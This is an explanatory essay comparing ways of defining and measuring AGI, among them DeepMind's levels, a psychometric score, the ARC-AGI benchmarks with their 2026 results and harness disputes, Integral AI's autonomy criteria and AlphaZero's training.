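This test does not quite match the 2023 levels. The sample includes people with and without a particular skill, so the "99th percentile" of 2026 may be easier to reach than that of 2023. But a system cannot make up for one weak faculty by doing well on "most" tasks. Burnell and colleagues also considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, which would be closer to the Superhuman level. They note that it is hard to put error bars on a maximum, and it would be harder still to show that a system outperforms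 every human alive.

Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three hypothetical systems. They did not score a real system because there are hardly any good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests that do exist are public. When DeepMind announced the framework, the researchers launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for data scientists, for people to build the missing tests. Two and a half years after DeepMind published the levels, placing a system on them still required judgement.

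### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades of breadth

DeepMind's table has five grades of performance above zero but only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind object to this split because anyone who wants to forecast the effects of an AI system needs to know how narrow or general it is. Their own scale has five grades of generality above a null grade, G.0, for a system that cannot do any task.

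| Grade | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call on different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks across the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
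| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain | None |

The objection is a fair criticism of the table but a little unfair to the idea behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. That range can be wider or narrower, but they didn't divide it into degrees. As a result, the narrow column includes both a program that plays only Go and Siri, which can set an alarm, play a song and report the weather.

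The five grades are also incomplete, because they lack percentiles. A system reaches G.4 if it can "successfully operate" across most domains, but readers have to decide how well it must perform to meet that standard. G.3 is very broad, covering both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only reply to messages, and a later model that could operate a computer. Combining the grades with DeepMind's percentiles would specify how well a system must perform, but the resulting table would have about thirty cells and no agreed way to fill them in.

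### A score built from intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* lists abilities and gives scores for two real systems, which DeepMind's levels do not. Hendrycks and his co-authors define an AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...", meaning the breadth and depth of that person's abilities. Because the standard is one educated person rather than the combined expertise of all of them, an AGI need not be able to do every job in the economy. Like DeepMind, they leave out physical skills. They also distinguish AGI from several other milestones, such as "Recursive AI", which could carry out AI research and development without human input.

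"A Definition of AGI" uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence to turn "well-educated adult" into a test. The theory is based on more than a century of research with factor analysis, a statistical method that starts from many people's results on many tests. When people who do well on one kind of puzzle also tend to do well on certain others, the method groups those puzzles as signs of a shared ability. The resulting hierarchy has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Since the late 1990s, the designers of almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals have followed CHC theory, explicitly or not.

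Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10% of the total.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Everyday facts, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a missing letter, answer questions on a document, write a paragraph, correct typos | 6% | 10% |
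| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Draw deductions, spot patterns, infer what someone else knows, plan a trip | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reorder a list, compare sounds, follow a long film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a name, a story or a layout from an earlier day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
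| Visual processing | Describe and generate images, rotate shapes mentally, solve mazes | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, speak naturally, repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Read, copy, calculate, react and move a pointer quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 most in mathematics, reasoning and hearing. It scored zero for storing new memories and, like GPT-4, got none of the four points available for not inventing facts. In 2023 DeepMind had cited both mathematics and factual accuracy as reasons for ranking chatbots at Level 1. By this measure, the weakness in mathematics had gone within two years, but factual accuracy had not improved.

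The total is inexact because the definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and a person grades the system by hand with the best tests available. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. They see specifying tasks as a strength, because a model can learn the answers to a fixed set of questions and still be unable to do the task. But Burnell and colleagues cite the definition as an example of existing work and complain that such efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. Full marks represent a highly proficient person who has mastered every area on the list. Many well-educated adults would fall short, since they could not evaluate an integral or describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council, both of which are among the sample questions.

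The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but they have not published a later score to check that prediction against.

### Averages and the zero for memory

Each ability is worth 10%, so the total is an arithmetic mean, and a high score in one ability can make up for a low score in another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth scores 90%. If the tenth is long-term memory storage, that system can't remember what happened the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case and compare the condition to amnesia. They concede that the total could mislead and advise people to report all ten scores alongside it.

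Other averages fall further when one score is low. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and it falls further still. The next table shows how the averages change for a system with nine perfect scores as the tenth improves.

| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
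|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The arithmetic mean falls only slightly when one of the ten abilities is missing. The geometric mean is too sensitive, rising from 0% to 63% when the score for the tenth ability goes from zero to just above zero, an improvement no one would notice in use.

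*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a score that avoids choosing one type of average. It starts with the generalised mean, ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p), where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The generalised mean is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

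GPT-5's score falls from 58% at p = 1 to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and roughly zero below that. Fourati starts from 58%, but the current version of the definition gives 57%. The overall score is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The argument for a stricter score is that mental abilities depend on one another. In people, a poor working memory holds back reasoning, so an average may overstate how well a system with one very weak ability does in practice.

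GPT-5 has a zero, so its geometric mean should be zero rather than 16%. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks to keep the formula usable, and the results depend heavily on that floor. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and its overall score about 36%. A 1% floor is defensible because the tests are scored in whole points and don't measure the difference between no memory and a slight one.

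As outside support for the 24% score, Fourati notes that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence because the score and the benchmark measure different things, and a benchmark's makers can lower everyone's results by choosing harder puzzles.

Fourati's better point is about developers' incentives. A developer trying to raise GPT-5's arithmetic mean could put off fixing its memory for a long time. If its score for storing memories rose from zero to 30% of full marks and everything else stayed the same, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, about as much as it would gain from small improvements to its hearing. Its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%.

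The choice of average does not affect what counts as AGI, though, because the definition requires 100%, and each of these means reaches 100% only when all ten scores do. The dispute is about how to describe systems that score below 100%.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Melanie Mitchell's point about the bar exam also applies to intelligence tests. Psychologists include tasks such as repeating digits backwards because people who do them well also tend to do well at many other things, but this may not be true of machines. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers and that researchers should check their validity before using them.

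GPT-4 got no marks for letters, where one question asks which letter is missing from a word like "door", and full marks for writing clear paragraphs. It is hard to imagine a person with those results, since anyone who can write an essay can spell a simple word. In an adult, the wrong answer would be evidence of illiteracy, but GPT-4's failure reflected how it takes in text, in chunks that are often longer than a letter.

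There are two decent replies. The first is that many items on the list directly test the task of interest, so nobody has to infer anything from the result. A system that can't say what its user told it yesterday can't remember yesterday's conversation, whatever psychologists have found about people. The second is that Hendrycks and colleagues treat passing a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend rephrasing questions to catch systems that have memorised the answers. These replies work better for memory or transcription than for reasoning, where a handful of puzzles has to represent the general ability to deal with unfamiliar problems.

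A harder version of the objection is that many systems make up for their lack of long-term memory by rereading a huge amount of text each time, and for their unreliable recall by searching the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

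But if the workaround became efficient and reliable, it is not obvious why it should count against the machine. Burnell and colleagues would let a system use its built-in tools during testing. A system that kept good notes and consulted them could then pass a test of recalling last week's meeting, just as many professionals with poor memories rely on notes. So the disagreement is partly empirical. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the workarounds fail on long tasks, longer tests should expose the failure, and testers would not need to forbid the tools.

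### Are equal weights arbitrary?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they weighted the ten abilities equally to prioritise breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 66%. If long-term memory storage made up 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the score would fall to 44%. The weights within each ability are at least as debatable. For example, planning counts for 1% of the total, the same as moving a pointer quickly.

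The strict threshold of 100% also means that the choice of weights can't affect whether a system reaches it, because a system with full marks in everything gets the same total under any weights. The result then depends only on what is on the list, which at least comes from a long line of research into human abilities rather than from whoever built the system.

The defence holds only if the threshold is 100%, and one reason to lower it is that most well-educated adults would not score 100% themselves. If the threshold were 95%, a system could qualify without being able to plan or work out a rule from feedback, provided it lost no more than three points elsewhere. Both the weights and the choice of average would then affect whether a system counted as AGI.

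## Learning efficiency as the measure in the ARC tests

DeepMind's levels and the psychometric score mostly measure what a system can already do, so they give the same credit to a system that learned chess in an afternoon as to one that needed a million games. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought such measures left out intelligence itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he published a set of puzzles to test for it. On ARC-AGI-3, the latest successor to those puzzles, AI systems went from almost complete failure to nearly perfect scores within about six months in 2026.

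### How to buy a skill

A developer can improve a system's skill at a known task, without making it better at anything else, by writing knowledge of the task into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or by supplying more data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it repeats the move from the closest stored one. With enough recorded play, it could master the game and still be useless at any other.

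His real example was OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top human players, but within days of the public being able to play against it, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Like Mitchell on the bar exam, Chollet argues that skill at chess reveals less about a machine than about a person, since the machine may have taken one of these shortcuts. His definition therefore takes account of four things besides skill:

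- Scope is the range of tasks under consideration. Chollet thinks no intelligence is general in an absolute sense. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points and surprisingly bad at finding the longest. He would compare machines with people on human tasks only.
- Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system has before it starts on a task.
- Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. A slow learner, which needs to hear things several times, uses up more of it.
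- Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test demands beyond what worked in practice. If the simplest rule that worked in practice also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

In simplified notation, intelligence is the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

v × s × G / (P + E)

where v is the value people place on the task, s is the skill the system reaches, G is the generalisation difficulty, P is prior knowledge and E is experience. Chollet measures the last three by the length of computer programs. If a system's starting state already contains a fifth of the information in the shortest program that does the task well, P is 0.2.

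Suppose two systems reach full skill (s = 1) at a new card game with v = 1, G = 0.5 and P = 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.5/0.5 = 1. The second needs 0.8 and scores 0.5/1.0 = 0.5. They play equally well, but the first is twice as intelligent by this measure. The real formula cannot be calculated exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so any practical test can only approximate it.

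A machine that could do every job when it was built, but never learned anything afterwards, could satisfy OpenAI's charter. It would score close to zero on Chollet's measure, because its makers had left it nothing to work out. An employer would probably be very happy with it until a job came up that its makers had not foreseen. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the sprawling everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet himself doesn't claim to have found the "one true" definition.

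### From static puzzles to games without instructions

Each puzzle in Chollet's original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires only knowledge that people probably have from birth or soon after, such as the knowledge that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. This keeps prior knowledge roughly equal between people and machines.

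AI systems did poorly on the puzzles until 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to solve them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set in 2025. The foundation now believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own code for turning numbers into colours, although nobody had given it that code. This suggests that Gemini had seen ARC material, but doesn't show how much that contributed to its score.

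*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes a set of 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. (People still trained the models beforehand, so this is not learning without human input.)

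The designers also wanted each game to be new. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games and withheld 110, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. On this basis, ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

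### Counting actions

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes. In the paper's example, a person finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI system takes 100. The ratio is 10/100, or 0.1, and squaring it gives 0.01, so the system earns 1% for that level. Without the squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would still earn 50%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. The following hypothetical system does well at first and then gets stuck.

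| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% | 3/15 | 1.25% |
| 4 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 4/15 | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |
| **Game** | | | | | **11.25%** |

A system that finished all five levels using twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%, so a system can score low even if it finishes every level. A system that beats the human baseline on a level can score slightly above 100% for that level, but it can't score more than 100% for a game.

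Counting actions measures only part of Chollet's formula. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The count also leaves out training, so a developer could give a model some of the skill in advance by training it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize says it will discount such gains where it can, and hidden games make them harder to achieve, but nobody can tell from an action count how a model was trained.

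### The results of 2026

At the March launch of ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The human baseline was then set by the second-best of ten players. In April, ARC Prize's revised paper used roughly the median of the players who finished a level, and Opus 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

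| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | None beyond a common prompt | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the test's makers, who had expected that AI would still need more exploration than people even when it could finish the games.

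Astra cost much more per game than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid the testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### One model, two scores

Models such as Astra write out private reasoning before they act. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not its reasoning, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

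The Provider Adapter harness makes both changes, while under the Standard harness a model relies on whatever notes it keeps. Astra's score depended more on the harness than on how long the model reasoned. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard result.

ARC Prize values the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It also has good reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses. With one built at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, because the strategy people had built into the harness worked only on the first. ARC Prize adds that the 97.1% score shows the model isn't limited by trouble reading the grid, though *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial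 Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning.

Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, also reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its custom harness, against the official 30.16%. ARC Prize has not verified the many results that developers report themselves, and *Schema* (2026) notes that the hidden games are not generally available to researchers. Scores on the public games prove little, because those games are easier and a program can get 100% on them just by replaying a person's moves.

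According to Noqta, a technology site, Chollet would exclude harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings that any customer can use. His 2019 formula supports this distinction, because a harness containing strategies for mazes adds to the system's prior knowledge of the task, while a feature that retains a model's earlier reasoning contains no information about mazes. The human testers also remembered their reasoning from the previous move.

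The Standard scores are the fair ones for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including TNW's own, that set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that Sol scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. But the 99.9% is better evidence of whether any AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people, because developers can use the same memory features in real work. A model and its software earned that score together, and Burnell and colleagues would test the same combination.

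### A saturated test and moving goalposts

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that fails at games ordinary people can learn does not meet this definition. Mastering 55 such games may not be enough to meet it either, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and learning to run a restaurant or care for a patient involves neither.

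*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects more broadly that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. OpenAI's president nevertheless spoke of an "AGI era" when Astra came out. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that AGI has no generally accepted empirical test.

To people who think AGI has arrived, ARC Prize's caution can look like moving the goalposts. After AI systems beat the first test, the foundation made a second, then a third, and now the third isn't enough either. Chollet addressed an older form of this complaint in 2019, when he argued that critics were right to dismiss chess programs because skill at chess shows intelligence only in a creature that had to learn it. That argument doesn't answer the complaint about ARC-AGI-3, which he and his colleagues designed to measure learning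 itself.

Their better reply is that each test was meant to expose an ability that AI still lacked. The first required a system to infer a rule from a few examples, the second to combine several rules, and the third to explore and find its own goals. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, describes the same progression. The foundation also announced the new requirements before ARC-AGI-3 came out, listing exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

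Semafor's headline, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, oversold what ARC-AGI-3 could do. Chollet claimed in the article that rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize still says the same about Astra.

So the charge of bad faith fails, but the series still has no set endpoint. ARC Prize says it measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, and calls that gap a moving target. Every version so far has been designed to be easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, so one natural place to stop would be when nobody can devise such a test.

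ARC Prize may abandon that rule in its next test. In its September post, it did not name a successor to ARC-AGI-3 but said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. Members of the public typically needed about eight minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-3 game, but few of them could make a scientific discovery or build a better AI system. A machine that failed such a test might therefore still learn as well as most people do.

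## Integral AI's definition by learning without human intervention

Before any AI system played the games in ARC-AGI-3, its developers had trained it on huge amounts of human writing and decided what to reward. Some definitions of AGI rule out such help, at least for part of a system's learning. One comes from Integral AI, a small company in Tokyo that also claims to have built a model that meets the definition.

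Integral AI (2025) announced on 8 December that it had tested "the world's first AGI-capable model". Jad Tarifi and Nima Asgharbeygi, who both used to work at Google, founded the company in 2021. Integral AI uses three criteria to decide when AGI has arrived:

- Autonomous skill learning: in "novel domains", a system has to pick up completely new skills by itself, with no existing datasets and no help from people.
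- Safe and reliable mastery: learning must occur "without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects".
- Energy efficiency: the total energy cost of learning a skill must be "equal to or lower than that of a human acquiring the same skill".

The definition could be a good one even if the company's model does not meet it. It is also unclear how much the company is claiming. In its statement, the company calls the model "still in its infancy" and "AGI-capable", which suggests that AGI itself is still to come. But a model that met all three criteria would already be AGI by the company's own definition, and the company does not explain in the statement what was missing if its model fell short.

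The safety criterion is unusual in a definition of AGI. RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* (2025) reports Tarifi's example that a robot learning to cook shouldn't burn down the kitchen. Most people learn to cook without starting a fire, but nobody does it without unintended side effects, such as a ruined pan. The requirement is sensible for a product, but a careless learner can still be very intelligent, so the criterion mixes how capable a system is with whether it is safe to use.

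### What the company has shown

Tarifi describes a model that plans, acts and produces its own training data as it goes. *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* (Danaylov, 2025) summarises an interview in which Tarifi said that the model also "dreams" to consolidate its memories and keeps updating itself without catastrophic forgetting. Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills when it trains on new ones. Danaylov found the claim credible, but his summary contains no measurements.

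The public evidence consists mainly of demonstrations. *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*, a post on a software vendor's blog, describes three. In one, a simulated agent explores an unfamiliar house without a map and answers questions such as whether somebody left a mug in the bedroom. It chooses where to look by predicting several possible futures and selecting the one most likely to answer the question. In another, a system recognises objects in a picture by looking at a few small patches rather than the whole image.

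The remaining demonstration is Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, in which one wrong push early on can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The model first solves puzzles by slow search and gradually learns to choose good moves quickly. RoboHorizon reports Tarifi's claims that the model learned both the rules and professional-level strategy from scratch, and that the company used similar planning in a logistics project for Honda's research arm. Sokoban is a reasonable test of planning, but *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?* points out that in 2017 DeepMind published work on agents that planned in Sokoban. One would need to know how many puzzles Integral AI's model practised on, and how it did on harder ones, to judge whether it learns unusually well.

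The robot trials are the most directly relevant to the definition, but the company gives the least detail about them. In its statement, it reports that robots "were observed acquiring new skills in real-world environments without human supervision", but doesn't specify the robots, the skills, the number of attempts or the success rate.

Three months later, Lee's *Ex-Google AI researcher launches robotics startup 'Integral AI' in Tokyo* described the work that the company began in 2021 with the car-parts maker Denso. Denso's industrial robots learn new skills by observing demonstrations, so people supply the examples. Tarifi told Lee that the next step was for a robot to teach itself how to carry out an operator's instruction, such as "make a coffee". The two accounts are compatible if the robots in the trials learned simpler things, or if the Denso work uses different software. But a robot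 that teaches itself to make coffee is a fair example of what the autonomy criterion requires, and Tarifi described it as a future step.

*The Silent AGI Breakthrough?* reports that the company has published neither of the two quantities that its energy criterion compares, and found no technical paper, code or benchmark results. RoboHorizon noted in December that outside scientists had not verified the results and that the company had written the test it said it had passed. Nobody has refuted the claim, but the company has published very little that others could test. In March 2026 the company, which had 15 people and had raised about $5.5 million, was seeking another $10 million to scale up the model and prepare it for release.

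### AlphaZero and the parts of human intervention

No machine could meet a definition that excludes every kind of human help, from data to evaluation, because people have to build the first machine, even if AI systems later build their successors. AlphaZero is a useful case for distinguishing the kinds of help because DeepMind describes it as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied AlphaZero to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It contains a neural network that takes in a position on the board and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, p, for the possible moves. The other is a number, v, that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random settings, so its first outputs are useless.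 It improves by repeating four steps:

1. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game. Before each move it simulates many continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising and that it hasn't tried much. This search yields a new list of move probabilities, π.
2. When the game ends, the program uses the rules to score the result, z, as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large settings. The squared term is the error in the predicted result. The other term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search.
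4. The adjusted network guides the search in later games.

For example, if the network estimated a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it had estimated 0.9, the error would be 0.01. The network also guides a search that usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, and it learns from those moves.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, a champion program whose features human experts had refined for years. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. The next table compares what people gave AlphaZero with what they might give a child taking chess lessons.

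| Kind of help | AlphaZero | A child taking lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No human games, but the exact rules, which let it generate its own | Books and famous games |
| Labels | None from people; its search supplied the moves to imitate | A teacher's remarks on good and bad moves |
| Goals and rewards | +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game | The aim of the game, and perhaps praise |
| Learning algorithm | The network, the search method and nearly all their settings | None; the brain's way of learning evolved |
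| Supervision during learning | No coaching, but people fixed the length of training | Lessons and corrections |
| Evaluation | Matches against other leading programs | Tournaments and ratings |

AlphaZero needed less help than the child in some rows of the table and more in others. It could learn without human games because people had given it a perfect simulator with an exact definition of winning. It could play millions of simulated games, and the score at the end was always correct. Nobody can write down the rules of nursing in this way, or a formula that returns +1 when a patient has had good care.

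Human evaluation doesn't intervene in learning if people only measure the finished system. It becomes part of training if they use the results to decide which version to keep or what to change. This selection can also be done without a person. AlphaGo Zero tested each new version against the best previous one and kept it if it won at least 55% of the games, and its successor, AlphaZero, dropped that step. A definition that bans human evaluation therefore has to specify whether it bans measuring a system or selecting it.

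### How much energy does a chess player use?

AlphaZero also shows how much the energy criterion depends on what one counts. *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?* puts the power of a human brain at about 20 watts. At that rate, the brain of someone who practises chess for 10,000 hours uses about 200 kilowatt-hours. Silver and colleagues generated AlphaZero's games on 5,000 specialised chips. If each chip drew 40 watts, a figure assumed here for illustration, the chips used 800 kilowatt-hours in the four hours before AlphaZero overtook Stockfish. That is four times the human figure, so AlphaZero would fail the criterion.

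But a brain needs a body, and a whole person uses roughly 100 watts. At that rate, the human player used 1,000 kilowatt-hours and AlphaZero passes. AlphaZero would fail again if its total included the energy for cooling the chips and for earlier failed experiments. The human total would also rise if it included the energy used by the teacher, or by the player during childhood while learning to see and count. Integral AI's phrase "total energy cost" doesn't specify which of these to include.

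Energy use is also a poor measure of how much practice a learner needs. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, so AlphaZero had about 240 times as much practice. More efficient chips would reduce AlphaZero's energy use but not the number of games, so it would still be a slow learner by Chollet's measure, which counts experience.

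### Does an AGI have to learn alone?

Human-level intelligence cannot require learning without any help, because no human learns that way. The child in the table gets help with data, labels, rewards and supervision, and nobody takes this as evidence that the child lacks general intelligence. Medical students learn from textbooks and from surgeons who stop them before they make a mistake. A student who learned surgery only by trial and error would be a worse surgeon and would fail Integral AI's safety criterion.

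A more lenient reading of the autonomy criterion avoids this problem. A system could be trained in any way, provided that it could then learn more skills without new data or help. This is closer to what people do when they work out how to use an unfamiliar appliance. But this reading also lets in large language models, which Integral AI presents its model as surpassing. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is decent evidence that a model trained on human text can learn some new games by itself. Integral AI's model therefore has less claim to be first if the criterion permits such training, though forbidding it would exclude people too.

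Learning alone isn't sufficient either. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The algorithm was fairly general, since it worked on three games with almost no adjustment, but each program it produced was narrow. Integral AI asks for new skills in "novel domains" without specifying how many domains or how different they must be. A system that taught itself Sokoban and a few other box puzzles safely and using little energy might qualify. Requiring a broad range of skills would fix this, but the definition would then need a list of tasks and a standard for each, as DeepMind's levels do.

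Defenders can reply that a system that can't learn a new field unaided only reproduces what people have supplied, however many tasks it performs. It would have to wait for people to work out any new field and write it down. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent that never does this becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

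The history supports the need to learn from the world, but it is no reason to exclude human help. Newton ran experiments, but he also had teachers and a library. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, also used both sources. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated another 100 million by working with software that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton report that it was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A ban on existing datasets would disqualify AlphaProof, even though it produced about 99.9% of its proofs itself and solved problems that were new to it.

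### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to keep learning for as long as they exist. They accept that systems can become competent at many human tasks by imitating human data. But they doubt that imitation can produce superhuman ability in fields such as mathematics and science, because developers are running out of good human data and no dataset contains discoveries that nobody has made. Superhuman ability is a higher goal than most definitions of AGI set. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that the industry had quietly come to share their doubts that language modelling alone could lead to superhuman AI.

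Silver and Sutton point out that a chatbot typically carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. They would replace short conversations with a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, in which an agent acts, observes the consequences and adjusts. A health assistant, for instance, could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and change its advice as it learned what worked.

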